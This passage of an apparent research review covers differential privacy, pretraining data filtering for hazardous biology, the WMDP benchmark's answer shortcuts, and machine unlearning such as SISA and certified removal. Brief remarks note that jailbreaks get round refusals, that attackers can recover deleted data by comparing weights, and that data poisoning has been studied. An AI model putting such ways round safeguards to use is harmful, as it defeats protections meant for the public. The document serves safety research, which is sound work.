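The filters in *Deep Ignorance* judge documents one at a time. They look for terms from a fixed list, and one version passes some of the documents with two or more matches to a fixed classifier, which decides. But O'Brien and colleagues also kept the amount of training constant by repeating some of the remaining data or substituting documents that the classifier had approved. If a developer fixes the total number of tokens in advance and draws them all from the documents that the filter keeps, ε is still 0. If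 the developer instead sets the total to match the size of the unfiltered data, the model depends slightly on how much text the filter removed, so ε is no longer exactly 0. Even so, a model would learn hardly any biology from the amount of deleted text.

More seriously, the guarantee covers only what the filter caught. Training on the remaining text with DP, as Google did for VaultGemma after filtering out certain personal information, would not make up for a filter that missed many documents. A filter that caught 99.9% of the 24,453 documents would leave about 24. At ε = 2, the simple group rule gives those 24 an ε of 48 as a group, which sets no useful limit on anything easier to guess than a cryptographic key.

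The remaining text may also imply what the filter removed. An ε of 0 means that the model is exactly as informative as one trained without the removed documents. If ordinary biology textbooks are enough to work out a hazardous method, both models may be able to do it. How well filtering works therefore has to be tested empirically, because it depends on the filter's errors and on what a model can infer from the remaining text.

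### Near access-freeness

DP and filtering limit what can affect the weights. Other proposals limit what comes out of the model. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed one for copyright, called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, the developer chooses a "safe" model that never had access to C. In its strictest form, the definition requires that for every prompt x, every output y and every work C,

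p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the output, safe_C is the probability under the safe model, and k is a number of bits. Suppose the safe model produces a near-copy of a certain poem with probability 2^−200. If k is 20, the protected model produces one with probability at most 2^−180.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. If only one model has memorised a passage, the other gives it a tiny probability, and the combined model almost never produces it. A fact that appears in both halves survives in the combined model, as shared knowledge does with DP.

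When a work appears in up to m documents, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into m + 1 parts so that at least one part is free of the work. A topic covered by 24,453 documents could need 24,454 models, each trained on a tiny share of the data. Fewer models would be enough if the developer kept the whole topic out of one part, but that again requires a filter that can find the topic.

The developer therefore has to specify the protected works, the safe models, the measure of distance and an acceptable k. Vyas and colleagues tested the idea on language models of up to 350 million parameters. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 70B and two other large models. Its safe models had 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and were trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method mixes the predictions of a safe model and a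 large one, staying as close to the large model as a budget allows. The budget limits the average divergence from the safe model over the whole output, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens.

He and colleagues measured copying from 16 novels and looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap between the large model and the safe one. At the best of these settings, 53% of the claims that Llama wrote in short biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the 1.8-billion-parameter safe model alone. Generation was about 10% slower.

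The reduction in copying was measured in experiments, and the formal limit on copying can be much weaker. If the safe model gives each correct token a 5% probability, copying a passage word for word uses about 3 units of budget per token (in natural logarithms). The allowances that He and colleagues tested ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token, and the higher ones do not rule out such copying. No company seems to have said that it uses near access-freeness in a product.

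The definition also covers only one answer at a time. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a user who asks enough questions can sometimes reconstruct the whole training set, however small k is, because each answer may leak a little. In the method that takes the lower of two probabilities, k also varies with the prompt. Cohen constructs a case where a prompt describing only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, makes the model output the work itself. Cohen built these models as counterexamples, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

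A more basic problem for open-weight models is that the definition does not restrict the weights at all. Vyas and colleagues point out that their combined model may contain a full description of its training data. Anyone with the weights can run one of the underlying models alone.

### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that DP and near access-freeness are a poor fit for copyright law. The guarantees are too strict because copyright protects only original expression. Anyone may reuse a work's ideas and facts, and fair use allows some copying of the expression too. A guarantee that a work had almost no influence on a model also rules out these lawful uses. The guarantees are also too lenient because protected expression often appears in other works, so a model that was never trained on a novel may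 still have been trained on long passages of it found elsewhere.

Cohen agrees with both criticisms but replies that the aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, not to reduce all of copyright law to a formula. Such conditions can be stricter than the law but not more lenient. Cohen therefore adds the requirement that no more than one training item derive from any given copyrighted work. Under that condition, DP training limits the risk that a careful user copies a work by accident. Cohen thinks a dataset of tens of thousands of items could meet the requirement at considerable expense, but calls the task "hopeless" for a dataset large enough for pretraining.

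This seems a good answer for copyright, but it does not help with hazardous knowledge, which usually appears in many documents. Copyright also protects only the wording of a work, while a dangerous method is dangerous in any wording. Vyas and colleagues reason that leaking a few bits about a work is unlikely to infringe copyright, but two bits are enough to identify the right answer among four. If the safe model is right 25% of the time, as it would be by chance, then k = 2 allows the protected model to be right every time.

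### Limiting what answers help someone infer

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose a limit that does not depend on wording. They measure how much a model's answers raise an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. If confidence rises from a to b, the leakage is b · log(b/a). Using natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker is still far from confident in the conclusion. The guarantee caps the expected leakage over a fixed number of questions, for any questions the attacker asks and any prior beliefs within a stated set.

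A system can meet the cap by returning the model's answer only some of the time and otherwise returning nothing. If the worst possible answer would leak 1 and the cap is 0.1, the system can answer one time in ten. The caps add up over several questions, with an extra term when the answers depend on one another. Even without that term, the system would have to answer only about one time in a thousand to keep the total below 0.1 over a hundred questions. On every prompt where the developer applies this rule, the system becomes less useful to everyone in the same proportion.

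A better mechanism could reduce the loss, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. When the answer a vaccine researcher needs is almost the same as the forbidden one, any system that meets the cap must also withhold most of that answer from the researcher.

To use this guarantee, a developer would have to list the forbidden questions and the forbidden answers to each, describe what attackers might already believe, and limit the number of questions each person can ask. That limit does little if one person can open several accounts. The developer would also have to find the worst case over all combinations of prompts, which is impractical for a real language model. Glukhov and colleagues proposed the mechanism in theory but did not test it, and nobody seems to have used it at scale. Like near access-freeness, it offers no protection once someone has the weights.

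### What DP still protects in hazardous data

A hazardous dataset can also contain private information. Reports of a disease outbreak may include details about patients, and records of dangerous requests to a chatbot contain customers' own words. A developer training on this data can protect these people with DP by making each patient or customer the privacy unit, but the model still learns the biology.

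DP can also protect a hazardous detail that appears in only one document, if the detail is hard to guess from everything else. A long, unpublished genetic sequence might be hard enough to guess. A sequence that differs from a published one at a single position would be much easier to guess, so the guarantee would be weaker.

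## Filtering the training data

Developers already filter training data for reasons unrelated to weapons, commonly to remove duplicate pages and personal details. Results from that work show how far a developer can trust a filter when nobody can list in advance everything it should catch.

### Duplicates and personal details

Removing duplicates should reduce memorisation, because models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this by training three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on C4, a standard collection of web pages; one on C4 without near-duplicate pages; and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. When generating text without a prompt, the two models trained on deduplicated data produced about a tenth as much memorised text as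 the first. Most of the text that the models repeated came from advertisements.

The cleaning missed some copies. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the two deduplicated models were still better at completing passages that had duplicates in the original data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) offers a likely explanation. A program that compares hundreds of gigabytes of text needs a fairly simple definition of a duplicate, and copies that don't fit the definition get through.

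Later results were less encouraging. Nasr and colleagues found that deduplication only slightly reduced the total amount of text they could extract from Pythia, a family of open models, and that the deduplicated models emitted training text at a higher rate. They blame a deduplication method that was too coarse, but a finer one would not solve the whole problem. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that models also memorise some text with few or no duplicates, and approximate copies can be enough to cause memorisation.

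Filters for personal data look for fixed categories such as names, addresses and identification numbers. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that these filters reduce leaks but do not necessarily eliminate them. A filter can delete a patient's name and still leave a rare diagnosis and a small town, which may be enough to identify the person.

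Removing some people's data can expose other people's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers removed certain email addresses from a fine-tuning dataset, retrained the model and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not. Five models retrained without any removals revealed fewer addresses, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the old model had already nearly memorised the newly exposed addresses.

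Whatever a filter misses may also become easier to extract later. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes three models, of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, that had memorised email addresses from the published Enron archive. Further training that rewarded correct answers to harmless factual questions made those addresses easier to extract, although the new training data contained no personal information. The models never produced decoy addresses that they had not seen, so they were recalling the real ones rather than guessing. A developer who tests for leaks before this stage of training could therefore underestimate how much the final model leaks.

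Copyright filters have a similar problem with partial copies, as the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues showed. All these filters can reduce how much text an attacker extracts, but they guarantee nothing about text they miss.

### A filter for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a filter could keep out a whole topic. They started with WMDP's biology forget set, which consists of scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons, and a second set of 66,360 papers on general biology.

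O'Brien and colleagues' filter begins with a blocklist. They gave about 15,000 of the forget-set papers to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and had it pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Most are specialised, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

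A simple text search compares every document with this blocklist. Of about 410 million pretraining documents, 91.58% contained too few of the terms to need further checking. Documents with two or more terms can go on to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. Because the labelled papers looked very different from most web pages, they also had a Llama model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had a larger Llama model label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. The classifier rejects a document if it estimates that any part has more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

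The models were trained in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers, Wikipedia and practice questions. The "strong" filter removes everything that the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter works the same way in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second, where it removed only 4.96%.

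Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the compute needed for training. About two-thirds of that is for using Llama models to prepare the blocklist and examples, which a developer has to do only once. The compute the classifier needs depends on how much text it processes, not on the size of the model being trained, so the percentage should be lower for larger models.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differ only in their data, so comparing a filtered model with the unfiltered one measures the filter's effect. Such comparisons are rare in public research because they are expensive. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs.

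### WMDP and its shortcuts

Experts wrote the 1,273 four-option questions in the biology part of WMDP. The topics include virology, the history of bioterrorism and methods for modifying viruses. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is also a basic question in gene therapy.

Many of the questions are easy to answer without knowing any biology. Guessing at random gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They also found that three capable models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time when shown only the options, without the questions. The question writers had apparently put more detail and care into the right answers than the wrong ones.

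O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaner versions of the test. The first leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, so 868 remain. The second hides the options. A program gives the model the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers (adjusted for length), and counts the most probable as the model's choice. The model cannot compare the answers, so most of the shortcuts disappear. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

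The unfiltered model answered 73% of the 405 shortcut questions correctly, but only 43% of the others. Many papers on unlearning still use the full benchmark, on which a model could score in the forties without any knowledge of biology.

Even the cleaned versions test only whether a model can recognise facts, not whether it could guide someone through laboratory work. They also favour this filter, because its blocklist terms come from the same collection of papers that the question writers used. The filter is therefore probably better at removing what WMDP tests than at removing hazardous biology in general.

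### What the filtered models knew

Before any attempt to restore the missing knowledge, the models scored as follows:

| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, shortcut questions removed | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
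| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the options visible, they scored about ten points above that, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain why the ten-point gap appears only when the options are visible. Some of the gap could also come from real knowledge that the filter missed.

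Researchers tested whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer exam questions. Training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, with biology-risk terms filtered out, raised the WMDP scores of both the weak-filter model and the unfiltered model by only two points.

Filtering barely changed general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and almost not at all with the weak one. Each column describes a single trained model, so differences of a point or two between the filters may be due to chance. For example, the first row suggests that the weak filter removed more knowledge of hazardous biology than the strong one, which has no obvious explanation.

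The unfiltered model had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and its MMLU score is far below those of current models. Hazardous knowledge may be easier to remove from a weak model than from a strong one, which can infer more from the text left after filtering.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, got a smaller effect at Anthropic. They filtered out harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, using a small language model fine-tuned to recognise them. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, but most of the measurable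 knowledge remained.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is crude because a news article may contain one paragraph about a virus, and the developer has to either discard the article or let the paragraph through. Even small fragments can evidently teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages, even though its developers had trained it on English documents.

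Researchers tested whether filtering individual tokens works better than filtering whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted to train models that know little medicine but still know biology. Only about 23% of the documents in their training data had no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to their token-level labels. Filtering whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages in the training data.

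The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They used one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe and sort its features, and kept 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

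Processing a whole training set this way would take far too much computation. Rathi and Radford instead used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. They built it on a pair of language models that read the text in opposite directions, because whether "virus" is a medical word can depend on what comes after it as well as before. The classifier scored 0.894 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of its choices that are right. A classifier built on the larger ModernBERT-Large scored 0.812.

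The researchers filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words it reads. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

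Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical articles. They then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict the articles as well as each filtered one. To match the largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the compute they had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. By this measure, both methods became more effective as the models got larger.

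Under the usual rule for efficient training, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, token removal left the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, while document filtering left it about as good as one with roughly 330 million. Even the smallest model in the series has more than 22 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extending the trend beyond the measured range. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate, but token removal's advantage over document filtering is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably off.

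The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. On common health questions, models with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, or less. Their wrong answers included claims that botulism is caused by bullying, peer pressure and social media, and that a cold and Covid differ in their temperature.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

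Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, while scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed the same. Some loss is hard to avoid, because Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine. They compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology performance less.

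It is uncertain how this would apply to biological weapons. Clinical medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which makes it fairly easy to separate from the rest of biology. But a hazardous method may combine steps that are all routine in laboratories, with no distinctive words for a classifier to detect. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text about a subject, whereas a developer wants to remove the text that gives a model an ability. Some passages that contribute to an ability may not look relevant to it.

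Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training. A developer therefore cannot save much effort by filtering only the later, higher-quality data.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model trained on filtered data may answer dangerous questions with confident nonsense, and a developer would usually prefer it to refuse. But a model might need to know something about a subject to recognise questions about it. Earlier work on offensive text found that models trained on less of it were sometimes harder to teach to refuse.

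Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

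Their explanation is that refusal training on a filtered topic only requires a model to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Offensive text is harder to separate because it uses common words in a different way. In a further test that supports this, small models with token filtering could tell medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse an entire subject, but not to answer questions about one part of it and refuse questions about another.

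Filtering's success with refusals matters because a jailbreak can get round a refusal but cannot make a model produce knowledge it never acquired. The evidence so far comes from small models and undisguised, everyday health questions.

### What filters get wrong

Filters make two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. The keyword blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures but mistakenly attributes them to the filter's classifier.

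Neither figure measures how well the blocklist performs on ordinary web pages. About a third of the harmless documents in the test were web pages that O'Brien and colleagues included because the blocklist had flagged them, so each counted as an error. The recall figure is too high because the only hazardous web pages in the test were ones the blocklist had already caught, and the rest of the hazardous material came from papers like those used to build the list. A forum post describing the same methods in plain language might contain none of the listed terms.

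The real precision is probably much lower than 44%. In another version of the filter, the classifier removed a document only if it rated some part more likely hazardous than not. That version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, while the blocklist removed 8.42%. If the classifier's ratings are roughly right, about one in nine of the documents the blocklist removed was hazardous. Even the cautious version removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a report on oil prices, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

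Since removing so much harmless text lowered general scores only slightly, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That seems right for a small model with plenty of other text to learn from. But standard benchmarks would not show whether a model had become worse at, for example, answering a nurse's questions about Covid-19.

Hazardous text that gets through is a more serious problem. Shilov and colleagues measured its effect by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to filter out the Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish stories remained, the models' ability in Spanish recovered quickly. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately mislabeled some tokens. The first few extra errors did the most damage, and later ones did progressively less.

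Correctly labelled documents can also contain knowledge from a neighbouring subject. Shilov and colleagues trained some models on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and others without its medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. The second group was worse at those neighbouring subjects and also at biology, so the first group must have learned some biology from the neighbouring articles. The researchers propose confining a subject to one part of the network and then deleting that part, a method meant to tolerate such errors.

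A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to flag more text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough. A very aggressive setting removes nearly all the medical text and can remove most of the other text too. A large model can still learn general knowledge from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse on everything.

It is unclear whether text that a filter misses becomes more dangerous as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models got larger. They infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since their filter became more effective with scale even though 11% of its labels were wrong. Their evidence is probably more relevant, because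 poisoned documents are designed to have a large effect, unlike the textbook pages that a filter might miss. But they tested no model above 1.8 billion parameters, and they accept that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

A classifier that scores well on labelled examples does not guarantee a good filter. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting weapons-related text. The best, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.96, just ahead of their small fine-tuned model at 0.94. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter and trained a model on the filtered data, the model's score on weapons questions went up slightly. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, which may have been too unlike real web pages. Rathi and Radford tested theirs on real web pages and found that better classifiers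 did make better filters. Still, the only sure way to learn what a filter does is to train a model on the filtered data, and few groups can afford to do that at full scale.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers say they filter pretraining data for safety. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed statements from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but none of the statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, how, or with what effect. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford described basic filtering as part of the safety work at most leading companies.

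OpenAI has been the most specific about what it filters out. It filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused existing filters for weapons-related material, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies have the resources to filter this way, but that outsiders cannot tell whether they do. She attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright worries.

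Chen and colleagues at Anthropic describe their classifiers and results in some detail, but don't say how much text the chosen filter removed or whether Anthropic trained any released Claude model on the filtered data.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, shows that "safety filtering" need not include hazardous science. The developers of the Beam language model report removing duplicates, sensitive personal information and sexual content from its pretraining data. They leave detection tailored to "individual harms" for future work, and their account of the filtering gives no amounts or error rates.

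Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much hazardous knowledge these companies' filters keep out. A low benchmark score is not enough evidence, because later training could also have produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, particularly broad areas of knowledge, but lists cost, filtering errors and reduced data quality as obstacles.

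A company that runs its own model also has reasons not to filter heavily. It can monitor and block dangerous requests, many of its customers may be biologists, and a filtered model can still use hazardous information it finds through a search tool. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could create the fully capable model by further training the filtered one on the removed material, instead of starting from scratch.

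The case for filtering is stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights, since the developer can't monitor the model's use afterwards. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering also withstood far more fine-tuning than methods applied after training.

Secrecy about filters can also hide censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, warns that the same methods can suppress information about historical events or political views. Keyword filters can remove particular facts, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset this way, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. Publishing the criteria and the amount removed would help outsiders detect such misuse and judge whether a safety filter works.

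## Removing knowledge from a trained model

A filter works only before training, and only on material the developer already knows it doesn't want. Deletion requests and copyright complaints usually arrive later, and a developer may discover only by testing the finished model that it contains too much information about pathogens. Retraining without the unwanted data would be the most reliable remedy, but it is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning methods are cheaper substitutes. A few come with proofs about the resulting weights, but the ones researchers usually apply to large language models do not, so confidence in them depends on how well they are tested.

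### Exact unlearning by retraining on shards

Exact unlearning has to be equivalent to retraining from scratch without the deleted data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made this cheaper by limiting how much of the system any one record can affect. Their method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", and works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
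2. A separate model trains on each shard. The models never exchange gradients or weights.
3. Each shard consists of several slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. The program saves a copy of the weights before it adds each slice.
4. To answer a query, the system runs all the models and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.
5. To delete a record, the developer loads the copy saved before that record's slice was added, and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the record.

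The models for the other shards never saw the record, so they don't need to be retrained. Liu describes this kind of guarantee as "the algorithm is the proof".

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting one record affects only one shard, a twentieth of the data. If the record is equally likely to be in any slice, slicing saves about a third of the work of retraining that shard on average. It doesn't save more because the later stages of training use the most data, and the developer has to repeat them whichever slice the record was in. One deletion therefore takes about 3.4% of the work of a full retraining.

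The advantage shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. With these settings, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.6 times as fast as full retraining. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast. Thirty-nine random records fall into about 17 of the 20 shards on average, so most of the models need some retraining.

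Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. This lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, but by 19 points on ImageNet. Starting every model from a network pretrained on other data reduced the ImageNet drop to about two points, but the guarantee then covers only the data in the shards, and the pretraining data is as hard to delete as before.

Language models need far more data than these classifiers, so dividing the data is a serious handicap. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models because it requires too much computation and storage. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a developer would have to store 1,000 sets of weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 140 terabytes, and the developer would have to run 20 models for every query. Researchers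 were still developing SISA on small image classifiers in April 2026, when *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) described a series of variants.

Exact unlearning is more realistic for fine-tuning data. Al Mahmud and colleagues describe a method for recommendation systems that leaves the main language model fixed and trains small add-on modules on separate shards of the data. A deletion then requires retraining only the affected modules. For pretraining data, Liu suggests that a company collect deletion requests and carry them all out the next time it trains a base model. This is also exact, but it works only if people can wait until then.

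### Certified removal

Bourtoule and colleagues considered using differential privacy (DP) for deletion and rejected it. Any ε above zero lets a deleted record keep some influence, while an ε of zero for every record would prevent the model from learning. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) allows a small difference from a model trained without the deleted data, provided there is a proven limit on its size.

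As before, let M(D) be the model that training produces from dataset D. Let D∖x be the same data without record x. A removal procedure U takes the trained model, the data and the record, and returns an updated model. It achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set of possible models S,

Pr[U(M(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D∖x) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Retraining from scratch satisfies this with ε and δ both zero.

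The inequality has the same form as the definition of DP, but DP compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it, while certified removal makes the comparison only after the removal procedure U has run. The original model may therefore depend on the record to any degree. A model trained with DP satisfies the definition of certified removal even if U does nothing, but certified removal does not require DP. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. It offers no privacy, but deleting an example from its list removes that example completely.

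The limit that the DP guarantee places on extraction also carries over, even if the attacker first fine-tunes the weights on unrelated data, but it doesn't hold if the attacker also has the old weights. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites several attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. For an open-weight model, an attacker may not need the comparison, because other people still have the old version on their computers.

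A removal method can bring a model's weights very close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a removed record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give an example in which each training record has a feature that no other record has. Training gives that feature a nonzero weight only if its record is in the data. If a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.0001 instead of zero, anyone who sees the weight can tell that the record was there.

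Their own method therefore adds randomness. During the original training, it adds a random term to the loss, which shifts the final weights slightly. To remove a record, it estimates where the weights would have ended up without it:

w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient that the record contributed, and H (the Hessian) is a table of second derivatives describing how the loss on the remaining data curves around the current weights. This single correction, called a Newton step, leaves a small error that the earlier randomness hides. The program keeps a running total of the largest error each removal could have caused. When the total reaches a preset limit, the developer has to retrain the model.

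Removing a training example can be much faster than retraining the model. In one experiment, removing an image from a scene classifier took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. The classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but the added randomness and related settings lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual records were harder to remove than typical ones. Among handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones had the most influence on the weights.

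### Which models the proofs cover

The proof requires a linear model with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. With the usual penalty on large weights, there is a single best set of weights, and the method can estimate how much it changes when a record is removed. A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining without a record might lead to a different low point. Guo and colleagues list models with non-convex losses as unsupported.

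Formal guarantees of removal can cover linear models built on top of a neural network. In one test, a linear model classified film reviews using features from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on public text. Removing a review took 0.07 seconds. The certificate covered only the linear model, so if RoBERTa had memorised someone's phone number during pretraining, the number would have remained in RoBERTa.

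If the network itself learned from private data, the developer can train it with DP and use certified removal for the final layer. The total ε is the sum of the values for the two methods. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with DP.

Later research, such as *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), has gone beyond linear models. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses the case where the developer no longer has the original training data. But going from a deep network to a large language model is a big step. Liu observed in 2024 that many of the results related to differential privacy still applied only to convex models, and that such guarantees weaken as deletion requests accumulate.

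Al Mahmud and colleagues obtained a guarantee for language models by using differential privacy (DP) from the start. They first train a base model with DP-SGD, or on text in which a DP procedure has randomly replaced informative phrases with similar ones. They then fine-tune it to produce the version people use. When a deletion request arrives, they fine-tune the base model again on only the data they are keeping. This takes about half as much computation as retraining from scratch, and the resulting model performs similarly.

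The deleted record still had some influence on the base model, so the guarantee is only as strong as the base model's ε. DP training also lowers accuracy, and the loss was large for VaultGemma. No practical method yet seems able to certify the removal of ordinary pretraining data from a language model the size of current commercial models.

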